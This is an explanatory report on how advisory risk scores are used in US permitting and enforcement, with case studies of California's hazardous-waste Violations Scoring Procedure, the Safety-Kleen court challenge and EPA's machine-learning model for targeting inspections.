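# Advisory AI risk scores in government permitting: preventing automatic adverse actions and keeping an audit trail

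## Permits, risk scores and the ways a score becomes a decision

A permit is a government's permission, usually written and conditional, to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as running a large boiler, storing hazardous waste or working in a foreign country. The agency that grants a permit can also refuse it, tighten its conditions or revoke it. These are adverse actions, meaning official steps that harm the person or firm concerned, and so are suspensions and penalties.

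Some agencies now use data to compute a risk score for the people and firms they deal with. The score is a number or category that estimates how likely a problem is, such as a future violation. Agencies commonly present it as advice to the official who handles the file. Whether it stays advice depends on the rules, software and routines around it, and an outsider can usually tell only from the office's records.

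### One air permit from application to appeal

Air pollution permits in the United States are a convenient example because federal rules specify the permitting steps in detail. Title V of the Clean Air Act requires every large source of air pollution, and a limited number of smaller ones, to hold an operating permit that sets out the pollution controls it must meet. State and local agencies issue most of these permits, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a small number, according to its *Basic Information about Operating Permits*.

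Suppose a furniture factory with large paint-spraying lines applies to its state agency for a permit. The agency first checks whether the application is complete. Under *§ 70.7 Permit issuance, renewal, reopenings, and revisions* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an application counts as complete unless the agency asks for more information or reports a gap within 60 days. A factory with a timely and complete application does not break the permit rule by operating while it waits. A finding of incompleteness removes this protection, so the factory can face an adverse action before any engineer has looked at the emissions.

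Technical review comes next. Engineers work out which limits apply to the factory and draft conditions on emissions, monitoring and reporting, which can be stricter at this stage. They may also demand more information by a written deadline. A factory that misses the deadline loses its protection, even though the agency has already accepted its application as complete. The agency must state the legal and factual basis for the draft conditions.

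For an office leaning toward refusal, the procedure for EPA-issued permits is the clearest guide. Under eCFR's *§ 71.11 Administrative record, public participation, and administrative review*, EPA must first issue a notice of intent to deny, which counts as a kind of draft permit. It must also send the applicant a statement of basis with its reasons and give the public at least 30 days to comment, so the applicant can respond before the refusal is final. EPA's wider permit rules in eCFR treat notices of intent to deny or terminate in the same way.

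State permits also go through at least 30 days of public comment, and the agency must reply in writing to every significant comment. EPA can block a state's proposed permit by objecting to it. The state agency must grant or refuse the permit within 18 months of receiving the complete application.

Once the factory has its permit, it must let inspectors in, report its monitoring results at least every six months and certify its compliance at least once a year. eCFR's *§ 70.6 Permit content* makes any breach a ground for enforcement, for terminating or changing the permit, or for refusing to renew it. The permit lasts five years at most. Renewal repeats the whole procedure, and a factory that files late or incompletely loses its right to operate when the old permit expires. The agency can also reopen a permit early, normally with 30 days' notice. An applicant challenging an EPA-issued permit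 must use EPA's internal appeal before going to court, while appeals over state permits follow each state's own process.

The grounds for refusing to renew a permit include a breach that has happened, but not one that a computer predicts. Reopening a permit has a forward-looking ground, because § 70.7 allows it when the agency determines that it must revise or revoke the permit "to assure compliance." A prediction could most easily be used in the legal reasoning there, but the agency would still have to make the determination itself.

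### How an office makes a score, and what a threshold does

The older method is a points formula. People decide which facts count and how much, and a computer or a clerk adds up the points. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a published example, though it rates the government's own automation projects rather than permit applicants. Its 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and its 41 questions about safeguards carry up to 75. If a project earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage, puts the project in one of four levels, and higher levels carry stricter duties.

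A project with 90 risk points scores 53% of the maximum, which falls in Level III (51% to 75%). If it also has 60 safeguard points, exactly 80% of the maximum, its risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves to Level II, but with 59 it stays in Level III. Anyone with the questionnaire can repeat this calculation and find the point that changed the level.

In a model trained on past cases, a program sets the weights instead of a person. Developers might collect ten years of inspection records showing what the agency knew about each facility beforehand (its industry, size, earlier violations and late reports) and whether the inspector found a violation. The program searches for the weights that best predict the findings from the earlier facts, then applies them to facilities that nobody has visited lately. The output is often a probability. If the model is complicated, nobody may be able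 to explain the weights briefly. Gaps in the data also carry over to the model. If inspectors never tested for a certain solvent, plants that leaked it appear in the training data as clean.

Either kind of score affects no case until someone sets a threshold, the score at which the office treats a case differently. In an invented example, an agency oversees 1,000 facilities, 100 of which will break the rules next year. Its threshold flags 150 facilities, including 60 of the violators. The score is useful because a flagged facility is four times as likely to violate as the average one (40% against 10%). Yet the other 90 flagged facilities have done nothing wrong and will do nothing wrong, and 40 violators go unflagged. Lowering the threshold would catch more violators but also flag more innocent firms. Statistics alone cannot determine the right threshold, because it depends on what happens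 to a flagged facility.

### Four routes from advice to decision

An advisory output is a score or flag that an official may consider but that does not change anyone's legal position by itself. A decisive output determines the outcome. The same score from the same model can be either, depending on how the office has set up its process for using it.

An advisory score can become a decision *by rule*, when a regulation or written policy attaches a consequence to it. For example, a state regulation might require the agency to refuse renewal to any facility that scores above 80, leaving the official who signs the refusal no discretion. This route is at least visible, because anyone can read the regulation and challenge it.

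A score can become a decision *by software*, when the case-management system acts on a flag before anyone has read the file. For example, a high score might trigger an overnight notice of intent to revoke a permit, which the system mails under the name of an engineer who has never opened the case. Michigan's automated fraud findings against unemployment claimants happened this way.

A score can become a decision *by habit*, when officials don't have to follow it but almost always do. For example, a permit writer adds extra monitoring to every file marked "high" and to no file marked "low," whatever the engineering review found. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Other causes are workload and fear of blame, since an official who departs from a high score and turns out to be wrong takes the blame alone.

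An override is an official's recorded departure from what the score suggests. Researchers have counted overrides in Polish employment offices and in child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. But a low count does not prove automation bias, because a careful official will often independently reach the decision that a good score suggests. Score-blind review, in which officials decide files without seeing the score, is a better test. Suppose an office randomly chooses which flagged files to review score-blind, and officials tighten conditions in 60% of the files with a visible score and 35% of those without one. The gap of 25 percentage points is then a fair estimate of the score's effect on those decisions.

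The last route is *by extra burden*, where an office delays flagged files or demands more from their applicants without formally refusing anything. For example, it might send every flagged applicant a second and third request for data with ten-day deadlines, and send unflagged applicants none. In the air program, a request within the first 60 days stops an application from becoming complete by default, and missing a later deadline ends the applicant's protection while it waits. Some applicants will give up. This route is the hardest to detect because the file may contain no adverse decision to appeal.

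Governments draw the line between advice and decision in different places. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions applies whenever a system shows an officer a score during the decision-making process, even if the officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes permit applications among its examples. The directive doesn't cover systems that only apply straightforward criteria from legislation, so it might not cover a simple points formula written entirely into a regulation, even if that formula decided every case.

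The US federal test is narrower. A White House budget office memo treats AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with legal or other significant effects, as quoted in the legal alert *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the Office of Personnel Management (the federal human-resources agency), interprets that phrase for hiring. It says an output generally is not a principal basis if an appropriate official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. It adds that human oversight by itself does not exempt a system. This test would also be sensible for permits, because the official's work on the file is what keeps a score advisory, and a signature is poor evidence that the official did that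 work.

### What the file has to show

An explanation field can provide better evidence. This is a required entry in the case file that records the reasons for the score or for the official's decision. Its value depends on what people write in it. A reviewer learns nothing from "High risk per model" but can check the facts in an entry such as "Two monitoring reports late in 2025, both since filed; stack test passed in March; no added condition."

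An audit trail is a time-ordered record, protected against alteration, of what the system produced, what the official saw and what the official did. The definitions in *audit trail*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, center on the requirement that the record let someone reconstruct the sequence of events from beginning to result. If the trail shows that an official opened the score at 10:02, opened no other document and signed a refusal at 10:03, a well-written entry in the explanation field is much less convincing.

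The administrative record is the set of documents and reasons on which an agency based a decision, and which a court reviews. For EPA-issued air permits, § 71.11 in eCFR lists its contents, including the application, the statement of basis and every document it cites, the public comments, the agency's response and anything else in the supporting file. A score that an official consulted ought to be in the record, but it may never reach the file if it is kept on a separate dashboard. Applicants must also raise every issue they could reasonably have found by the end of the comment period. A factory that first learns of its score after that date has to argue that it could not reasonably have known about the score in time, and only then can it dispute the score itself.

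A court needs the official's reasons because a score alone does not justify an adverse action. Before a US federal agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires written notice of the "facts or conduct" that may warrant the action and a chance to show or achieve compliance, except in cases of willful violations or threats to public health, interest or safety. A probability of 0.82 is neither a fact about a factory's operations nor something the factory did, and the factory cannot fix it as it could a missing stack test. In formal hearing-based proceedings, the agency must also give findings and reasons on every material issue. State agencies are subject to their own procedural statutes.

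Federal courts can also set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, argues that agencies will struggle under this standard if their staff cannot explain what their tools produce. The court also needs to see the score, because reasons that an official wrote afterwards to fit an unmentioned score may look complete on their own.

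### The case for scoring and the case for limits

Agencies have good reasons to want scores. ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a recommendation from the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, notes that many agencies must police a growing number of firms and products without matching growth in resources. Algorithmic tools may make enforcement more efficient, accurate and consistent. In *Artificial Intelligence & State Environmental Protection Agencies*, written for the Environmental Council of the States, an association of state environmental agencies, Rakouskas and Grumbles (2026) similarly argue that agencies can use models that analyze compliance history to send scarce inspectors to the facilities most likely to break the rules, perhaps before any harm occurs. Permit offices also face backlogs and, in the air program, an 18-month deadline.

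An office without a risk score still has to choose whom to inspect and which applications to read closely. It may choose in response to complaints, by rotation or on an experienced inspector's hunch. A published formula can improve on hunches, because two inspectors may have opposite hunches about the same plant, and hunches leave no record that anyone could test for bias.

Karanicolas points out several problems that support limits on risk scores. Models learn from earlier enforcement, so they may miss new kinds of wrongdoing, and they handle borderline cases poorly. Contractors may invoke trade secrecy when outsiders ask how a tool works. Firms may learn to game a score, and if agencies respond by making the model more complex or adding randomness, the score becomes harder to explain to honest applicants. Karanicolas also doubts the usual remedy, putting a person in the loop, because human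 review is not always meaningful. Rakouskas and Grumbles want agencies always to keep the final decision. That rules out software that turns a score directly into a decision, but staff who formally make the final decision can still follow the score out of habit.

Much of this disagreement shrinks once we distinguish between using scores to choose inspections, where the arguments for scoring are strong, and using them to decide permits, where the arguments are much weaker. In the invented example above, the score flagged 90 innocent facilities. If a flag leads to a visit, the inspector finds nothing, and the visit takes a day or so and corrects the error. If it leads to refusal, 90 lawful businesses lose their permits and nobody finds out whether the predictions were right.

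ACUS recommends that agencies tell a regulated firm when a tool provided "a meaningful basis" for an action during an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution. That would help, but the phrase has no numerical threshold, and officials who follow a score out of habit may believe it wasn't a meaningful basis for what they did.

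## California's violation scores for hazardous-waste facilities

California's Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC), which issues hazardous-waste permits, has used a points formula called the Violations Scoring Procedure since January 1, 2019. The formula uses no machine learning. Each year DTSC converts the violations that inspectors have found at a facility into one number, which places the facility in one of three compliance tiers. If a facility falls into the worst tier and cannot get out of it, the rules require DTSC to start a process to deny, suspend or revoke its permit.

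The procedure stems from a 2015 state law, Senate Bill 673, which directed DTSC to set criteria for permit decisions and listed past violations as one factor to consider. DTSC's *Violations Scoring Procedure* (2019), a set of webinar slides, counted 78 operating facilities under the new rules, which treat, store, transfer or dispose of hazardous waste. The procedure does not cover sites that hold only a closure or post-closure permit.

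The score adds up past violations and does not predict future ones. Every point traces back to a violation that an inspector cited after a particular visit.

### From a violation to a tier

DTSC's *Hazardous Waste Facility Permitting Criteria* (2018), the text of the regulation, gives the full formula. Only Class I violations, the more serious of the two main classes in California law, earn points. DTSC staff rate each violation's potential harm as major, moderate or minimal, considering the substance, its amount and the threat to people, animals, drinking water and the wider environment. They also rate the facility's deviation from the requirement as major if the facility ignored the requirement completely or made it ineffective, moderate if the requirement still worked to some extent, and minimal if it worked nearly as intended. The two ratings together give the violation's initial score.

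| Extent of deviation | Major potential harm | Moderate potential harm | Minimal potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Moderate | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Minimal | 15 | 6 | 2 |

The point differences between cells are uneven. Lowering the potential harm from moderate to minimal takes off nine points when the deviation is moderate, but only five when it is major. The regulation defines moderate harm partly as a threat that is "more than minimal," so two careful inspectors could disagree slightly about a borderline case and give it very different scores.

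DTSC then raises the score for repeat violations by 25% for the second instance, 50% for the third and 100% for the fourth and any later one. The increase applies only if the facility received a written summary of violations within the past three years or the last three inspections, whichever period is longer. Correcting the earlier violation does not prevent the increase. A 20-point violation therefore scores 25 points the second time and 40 the fourth time.

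The points from one inspection add up to an inspection score. DTSC adds the inspection scores from the preceding ten calendar years and divides by the number of inspections. A facility is "acceptable" if its average is below 20, "conditionally acceptable" if it is at least 20 but below 40, and "unacceptable" if it is 40 or higher.

DTSC must send each owner the result by September 30 and publish the score and tier on its website by December 31. The owner's notice has to include every inspection score that went into the average, so the owner can repeat the calculation.

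### How the number of inspections moves the tier

DTSC's *Hazardous Waste Permit Decision Criteria* (2018), a presentation from the month before the rules took effect, gives the example of a facility inspected six times between 2010 and 2018. The inspections scored 41, 0, 25, 10, 0 and 15. The average is about 15, so the facility is acceptable.

If an inspector makes one more visit and finds no Class I violation, the total stays at 91 but the divisor rises to seven, so the score drops to 13. A second facility that had only the two worst of those inspections, the 41 and the 25, would average 33 and be rated conditionally acceptable, even though its violations total 66 points and the first facility's total 91.

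The effect is greatest when there is only one inspection on file. A single score of 41 makes a facility unacceptable. One clean inspection afterwards brings the average to 20.5, which is conditionally acceptable, and a second brings it to 13.7, which is acceptable.

DTSC divides a facility's total by its number of inspections because a plain total would count against the facilities it inspects most often. But DTSC largely sets the inspection schedule, so it has some control over a facility's tier even when the facility's conduct stays the same.

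A facility's score also depends on which kinds of visits count as inspections. DTSC's *Violations Scoring Procedure Revisions Listening Session* (2021) lists financial-records reviews, groundwater audits and complaint inspections alongside broader compliance evaluations. If a records review counts as a separate inspection, a clean one halves the score of a facility whose only other inspection was a bad site visit. A neighbor's unfounded complaint could also lower a facility's score by prompting a visit that finds no violations.

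DTSC's example miscalculates an inspection score as 41. The presentation gives 12 points to a violation with moderate harm and moderate deviation, then adds 25% for a repeat to reach 15. Two other violations, worth 6 and 20 points, bring the total to 41. The regulation gives such a violation 15 points, which the repeat increase raises to 18.75, so the inspection should score 44.75 and the facility about 15.8. DTSC's 2019 webinar slides print the correct matrix but keep the 41. The facility is acceptable either way, but the same error in a real case near 40 could leave a facility in the middle tier when the regulation puts it in the unacceptable one. Because the weights are public, anyone who sees the ratings could find the error by recalculating the score.

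DTSC soon concluded that the formula needed revision. Its *Violations Scoring Procedure Update* (2021) listed problems with the averaging of scores, their timing and the definition of an inspection. According to the update, the rules also did not account for changes of ownership or clearly exclude violations during off-site transport. At the listening session the following month, staff presented the options of shortening the ten-year window to three or five years, dropping the divisor, dividing five years of scores by five, or giving recent inspections more weight.

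Each option would favor different facilities. Without a divisor, the facility with six inspections would have 91 points and the one with two would have 66, reversing their order. With a fixed divisor of five years, a year without an inspection would count the same as a year with a clean inspection, which would favor facilities that inspectors seldom visit.

DTSC planned to submit revised rules for approval in the summer of 2022, but the original formula remained in place after that date. DTSC's *Procedimiento de Puntuación de Infracciones* (2023), a Spanish-language fact sheet, still describes a ten-year sum divided by the number of inspections. As of November 2024, *Definitions and Applicability* in the California Code of Regulations still had the 2018 wording for the definition of a compliance inspection, which DTSC had singled out for revision.

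### What each tier triggers

An acceptable facility faces no further permitting consequences under the procedure.

The owner of a conditionally acceptable facility must pay for audits. Within 60 days of the notice, the owner proposes at least three independent auditors, each with a relevant degree or professional license and five years of experience auditing hazardous-waste facilities. DTSC approves one or, if it rejects them all, chooses an auditor itself. The owner must deliver a first audit report within 270 days of the notice and a second between 180 days and a year after the first. Each report must include a plan to correct any problems the auditor found, and the plan's deadlines become enforceable once DTSC approves it. Federal facilities may use an internal auditor.

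DTSC may also shorten these facilities' permit terms, restrict the activities their permits allow, add conditions or require projects that benefit the surrounding community. The score alone triggers the audits, but an official decides whether to impose these extra measures.

The regulation says that DTSC "shall" start a process to deny, suspend or revoke a facility's permit once its placement in the unacceptable tier is final. DTSC must also order whatever steps it considers necessary to bring the facility into compliance, which may include training, repairs, more monitoring or shutting down the unit that caused the violations.

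After the process has begun, DTSC can still grant the permit, but only if it makes written findings supported by substantial evidence. It must find that granting the permit poses no threat to public health, safety or the environment, that the owner has already made enforceable improvements that will prevent future violations, and that continued operation will bring "substantial and overriding benefits" to the people of California. Such a permit lasts at most five years, instead of the usual maximum of ten, and must include audits and measures to offset the harm.

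According to a legal alert published by JD Supra when the rules were new, the system makes every inspection and every challenge to an alleged violation more consequential for companies. Before 2019, a company might reasonably have paid a small penalty and considered the matter closed. Now the same violation stays in the average score for ten years.

### Disputing a score before it takes effect

A facility has two opportunities to object, and they cover different questions.

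Facility owners can first dispute the points assigned to their violations. The Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC) sends the owner a provisional inspection score, itemized by violation, with the inspection report. The owner then has 60 days to file a written dispute that sets out the disputed facts and law and includes any supporting documents or photographs. DTSC may extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days. The department's director or a delegate must answer in writing within 90 days and briefly explain any full or partial refusal. The owner does not automatically win the dispute if the answer is late.

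An owner who doesn't dispute the score in time loses the right to contest it later, including in court. In practice, owners must therefore dispute even a small score that has no effect yet.

The middle tier's audit duties do not take effect until every underlying inspection score is final, and an owner can wait for a dispute to end before challenging placement in the unacceptable tier. However, DTSC includes provisional scores in the yearly average it publishes, so neighbors, customers and lenders may see a score that the owner is still disputing. If the owner wins, DTSC has 90 days to post the corrected figure.

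Only owners of facilities in the unacceptable tier get the later opportunity. They have 60 days to challenge the tier in writing, after which it becomes final if unchallenged. After receiving a challenge, DTSC has 60 days to announce a public meeting, where it presents its grounds, the owner responds and anyone may comment. DTSC must issue a written decision within 60 days after the meeting.

Here the owner must show that the facility can comply with its permit and all environmental laws, that its continued operation is unlikely to cause harm, and that its financial guarantees are in order. Correcting the arithmetic in the score is not enough to meet this requirement.

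The owner must also produce at least one audit report, of the kind the procedure requires, that shows an ongoing pattern of compliance. The procedure requires these audits from facilities in the middle tier, or from those in the bottom ("unacceptable") tier once their tier is final. Read literally, this means a facility that went straight to the bottom tier in the first year had no qualifying report and could not meet the test.

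### Safety-Kleen's challenge in court

The fullest legal test of the scores came from Safety-Kleen, whose facility in Newark, California, was in the best tier. The company acquired the site in 2013 and collects and treats used oil and other hazardous waste there. The California Court of Appeal recounts the dispute in *Safety-Kleen of Cal., Inc. v. Dept. of Toxic Substances Control* (2024).

In April and May 2019, DTSC inspected the site and documented two Class I violations. It issued a provisional inspection score of 26.25 in June. Under the published matrix, two violations can total 26.25 only if their initial scores are 15 and 6 and each is raised by 25% as a second instance. Safety-Kleen disputed the score, the dispute official left it unchanged, and DTSC made it final in December.

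One inspection of the site scored 26.25, which would have put the site in the middle tier if it had been the facility average. The facility score for 2019 was 17.36, which is acceptable. Safety-Kleen still sued in January 2020, arguing that minor violations had unfairly inflated the average and moved the site closer to the 20-point threshold, and so to extra requirements in the next period.

Safety-Kleen filed a second suit in November 2020 over the scores for inspections between January 2009 and December 2018. It had disputed those scores too, and the official had cut the scores for two violations to zero, lowered some others, and left the rest unchanged. The resulting facility score was 14.86. In both suits, the company asked the court to order DTSC to set aside the inspection scores and to declare that the way DTSC ran the program violated the company's right to due process, meaning fair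 procedure before the state takes something away.

The combined case concerned 16 violations. Some were releases of hazardous waste. Others involved cracked or worn containment structures, storage or treatment in unauthorized areas, and equipment the company had installed without notice or approval. Two were mainly paperwork failures, one involving inspection records and the other a training plan the company had not reviewed that year.

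The argument was mostly about classification, because Class II violations add nothing to the score. Safety-Kleen said that a Class I violation must pose a significant threat to health, safety or the environment, and that several of its violations carried only a minimal potential for harm. It also objected that DTSC had originally recorded eight of them as Class II and upgraded them years later, while computing scores.

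The Alameda County trial court ruled for DTSC on every point. It held that a violation can be Class I without posing a significant threat, that DTSC could upgrade the earlier violations, and that the individual scores were reasonable and supported by the evidence. It also found no merit in the due-process arguments.

The Court of Appeal affirmed the judgment in March 2024, but it decided only the classification questions. The statute lists separate grounds for a Class I violation. One covers any deviation significant enough that it could lead to certain failures, such as failing to prevent a release or to have money for closing the site. The court refused to add a "significant threat" requirement to that ground, reasoning that this could undermine rules that make operators keep enough money to meet their liabilities.

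The court partly agreed with Safety-Kleen about the upgraded violations. DTSC cannot turn a true Class II violation into a Class I unless the violation is chronic or the violator recalcitrant. But DTSC may correct the earlier label while scoring if the violation met the Class I definition from the start. The court declined to consider whether the evidence supported the classifications, because the company had not properly presented that argument.

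The published opinion therefore does not settle whether the scoring procedure satisfies due process. The trial court's view decided Safety-Kleen's case, but trial-court judgments in California set no precedent, as the Court of Appeal noted when it refused to consider one from another case. A facility that loses its permit after an unacceptable rating would have a stronger due-process claim than Safety-Kleen, which stood to lose very little at the time.

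The classification ruling means that a violation that added no points under its old label can add up to 25 points years later, or more if it is a repeat. The matrix assigns only 2 points to a violation with minimal potential harm and minimal deviation from the requirement. But completely ignoring a requirement adds 15 points even when the potential harm is minimal, the same as a moderate deviation with moderate potential harm.

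### How far the score decides

DTSC's webinar slides call the facility score "an additional tool to better support the permit decision-making process." The Spanish fact sheet likewise says that the permitting division considers the tier together with other information, then says that an unacceptable tier requires DTSC to start proceedings against the permit. Both statements are accurate because the score has a different role at each stage.

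The case for calling the score advisory rests on section 66271.55 of the regulation, which requires DTSC to conduct a complete review of a facility's compliance history whenever it decides to issue, deny, revoke, suspend or modify a permit. The review includes the facility's tier, less serious violations that earn no points, its safety record, financial guarantees and audit reports. If the information is readily available, reviewers must also consider whether the operator knew about or intended the violations, neighbors' complaints, other agencies' findings and how well the operator has cooperated. Officials therefore have real freedom when a facility scores below 40. They could refuse a permit to a facility with a score of zero because of its wider record, or renew the permit of a facility with a score of 35 after good audits.

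A score of 40 requires proceedings to be opened, even if no official has judged that the facility deserves them. It also makes denial the default, because officials then need special findings to grant the permit. Even if an engineer is convinced that a facility is safe and has fixed its problems, the regulation doesn't allow a permit unless the facility also brings overriding benefits to the state.

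The tier challenge is the main way for officials to depart from the score. It lets DTSC move a facility to the middle tier based on the facility's present condition. It is in effect an override that requires a public meeting and a written decision, which is far more than most offices require of an official who disagrees with a computer-generated score.

Staff exercise much of their discretion earlier, when they choose between "moderate" and "minimal" ratings. For example, a facility with three inspections totaling 120 points averages exactly 40. If staff had rated the potential harm of one moderate deviation as minimal rather than moderate, the total would be 111 and the average 37, and the facility would face audits instead of a revocation process. An applicant who wants to know who decided the case should therefore ask for the reasons behind each rating as well as the final arithmetic.

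In the first round, in 2019, DTSC rated 64 facilities acceptable, 9 conditionally acceptable and 5 unacceptable. The 2020 results, which it presented at the 2021 listening session, were 64, 11 and 3. In both rounds, 14 of the 78 facilities were rated below acceptable. These are early figures, since DTSC issues new scores every year.

The number of unacceptable facilities fell from five to three, possibly because owners won disputes or tier challenges, old inspections dropped out of the ten-year window, or new clean inspections lowered an average. The yearly totals don't show which of these happened or whether any facility lost its permit.

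At least one owner has challenged its facility's tier. DTSC's *Rho Chem Facility VSP Tier Challenge Presentation* (2021) explains the scoring in English and Spanish and shows that the public meeting comes before DTSC's decision on the tier. Determining how decisive a score of 40 is in practice would require following Rho-Chem and every other facility rated unacceptable to the end of its case and recording whether it kept its permit, on what findings and after how long.

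## The US EPA's model for choosing hazardous-waste inspections

EPA uses a machine-learning model to predict where inspectors would find violations, whereas California's formula adds up violations they have already found. The model ranks large quantity generators (sites that produce at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month) for inspection under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal hazardous-waste law. The ranking doesn't revoke any permits, but facilities near the top can expect an inspection.

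The model appears in EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, whose 2025 edition came out in February 2026. According to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the model is item 78 and the only deployed use that EPA classes as high-impact. The inventory entry says the model was trained on historical compliance data and lists its benefits as less staff time and better identification of likely violators. In an AI strategy published in October, EPA (2025) still called its enforcement-targeting model a proof of concept, but that passage cites the inventory as it stood in August 2024.

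### How the model scores a facility

EPA built the model with the University of Chicago's Energy & Environment Lab, starting in 2015. The lab's director describes the method in a slide deck, *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone 2018). The researchers used 15 years of records to derive tens of thousands of variables, including each facility's location, industry and enforcement history under RCRA and other laws such as the Clean Air Act.

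The program is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, each built a little differently, into one result. Each tree sorts facilities through a series of yes-or-no questions. The questions in the slides' sample tree are whether inspectors visited the site in the last year, whether it committed a violation in the last five years and whether it shipped more than five tons of waste.

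The risk score estimates how likely an inspection is to find a severe violation. This differs slightly from how likely the facility is to be committing one, because it also depends on what inspectors look for and how well they look. A facility owner in California can check a violations score with a calculator, but nobody could check this score that way, even with a printout of every decision tree in the model.

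The model is intended for EPA's regional offices and the states. In 2018, EPA planned to build it into the government-only version of its compliance database so that states could use it when planning inspections. The UChicago Energy & Environment Lab now reports that EPA uses the model to help choose sites nationwide.

### The field test

The researchers first tried the model on the past. They trained it on records from 2000 to 2013, had it predict the results for 2014 and compared its predictions with what inspectors actually found that year. Greenstone reported 50% more severe violations than EPA's own choices had found. Later accounts give slightly lower gains: 47% in ACT-IAC's *Enforcement Targeting* (2022), an entry in a government-technology group's collection of AI projects, and 46% in the abstract of the research paper, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*

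According to the lab's project page, *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, EPA's staff were not persuaded, so the lab proposed a test. It compared EPA's top candidates with the model's, both drawn from all the large generators eligible for inspection. The test ran for several years and each side chose half the facilities, according to a Bay Area Science notice for a talk on the project.

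In the preliminary results from 2018, 22% of the inspections EPA picked found a severe violation, compared with 40% of those the model picked. The paper's abstract gives the model's final advantage as 79%. The lab's web pages give 82%, which matches the relative increase from 22% to 40%, so that figure probably comes from the preliminary results.

Greenstone also projected the gain nationwide. EPA conducted about 1,190 RCRA inspections in fiscal year 2017. With the model, it could have found 214 additional severe violators in the same number of visits, or the same number of severe violators in 535 fewer visits. Both figures are calculated from the two hit rates and assume that the model's rate stays at 40% as EPA uses it for more inspections. The rate might well drop, because each additional visit goes to a lower-ranked facility.

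The test was an advance on earlier work. In a study of water-pollution inspections reported by Stanford News (2018), Hino, Benami and Brooks used existing records to make the case for machine learning. Under the Clean Water Act, EPA and the states regulate more than 300,000 facilities and can inspect fewer than 10% of them in a year, so even a modest improvement in targeting could matter a great deal. A hit rate doesn't show which communities gain or lose when a regulator adopts such a model, a question Benami later studied. In *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) treat the answer as depending partly on how designers build the model.

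Chicago's experience with restaurant inspections shows the value of a side-by-side test. The city began using a forecasting model in 2015. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) found that hit rates then rose for routine inspections, but also for visits prompted by complaints, where the analysts had expected no increase. Someone who compared only routine inspections before and after the change might have credited the model with an improvement that had other causes. EPA's test largely avoids this problem because both sides chose from the same pool of facilities during the same period.

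The Chicago analysis also questions the hit rate as a measure. Inspections are meant to reduce violations, but a rising hit rate can mean either that inspectors are choosing better or that restaurants are getting worse. The same doubt applies to hazardous-waste inspections, because a model can double the number of violations found without leading facilities to handle waste more carefully.

The size of the gain also depends on the details of the trial. Potash (2017), in *Randomization Bias in Field Trials to Evaluate Targeting Methods*, showed that a randomized trial can misjudge the difference between two ways of choosing sites, and advised Chicago's health department to use a survey-based design for a lead-hazard program. The result also depends on how the trial counts sites that both methods choose. Suppose the agency and the model each choose 100 sites, and 40 are on both lists. Inspectors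 find severe violations at 24 of the shared sites, at 6 of the 60 that only the agency chose and at 18 of the 60 that only the model chose. On the full lists, the model has 42 sites with severe violations and the agency has 30, a gain of 40%. If the trial counts only the sites that are on one list, the totals are 18 and 6, a gain of 200%. Anyone who wants to apply EPA's 79% figure elsewhere should first find out how the test counted the shared sites.

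### Facilities that nobody has inspected

A model like this can learn only from inspected facilities, because only an inspection gives a site a label such as "severe violation" or "no severe violation." Researchers call this the selective labels problem. According to the paper's abstract, the model's data represented only about 2% of sites, so the researchers ran the field test partly to find out whether the gain on past data would hold for the rest.

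An invented example shows how the problem can mislead an agency that oversees 400 metal platers and 600 laboratories. Inspectors have visited 100 typical platers and found severe violations at 40. They have also visited 20 laboratories, all at large universities with their own safety staff, and found violations at 2. The other 580 laboratories are small and have never been inspected, and half of them are breaking the rules.

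A model that uses only each site's industry gives platers a 40% risk of violations and laboratories a 10% risk, so the agency sends all its inspectors to platers. They again find violations at about 40% of the sites they visit, which makes the model look accurate, but the 290 small laboratories with severe violations go uninspected. More data from platers would make the agency more confident in the model without revealing those violations.

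Now the agency sets aside 50 inspections and draws the sites at random from all 1,000. On average, the draw includes 20 platers and 30 laboratories, and inspectors find severe violations at about 15 of the laboratories. Thirty visits give only a rough estimate of the laboratories' violation rate, plausibly between about a third and two-thirds, but they are enough to show that the 10% figure was far too low.

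The agency should estimate the overall violation rate from the new, random visits alone, or weight the old visits to reflect how few laboratories resemble the ones inspected then. If it simply adds the new results to the old ones, it gets 17 violations in 50 laboratory inspections, or 34%, and laboratories still rank below platers. The old visits pull the average down because they covered only the best-run laboratories.

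In EPA's field test, inspectors visited some facilities that the model selected and EPA's staff would have passed over. The test could not provide much information about facilities that both the model and the staff ranked low. A small random sample every year would cover those too, but random visits usually find fewer violations than visits chosen by a good model. That is hard to accept for an office already short of inspectors.

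The Chicago analysis repeats other researchers' warning that a government model should not predict an outcome the agency itself controls, because staff may then create a feedback loop. Inspection findings are partly such an outcome, because EPA and the states decide where to inspect, and those decisions shape the data for the next version of the model.

### What a high score can lead to

EPA presents its targeting tools as aids to staff. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that follows the agency, says EPA's position is that inspectors and scientists make the final enforcement decisions. That is an important safeguard, but the inspection itself also has consequences.

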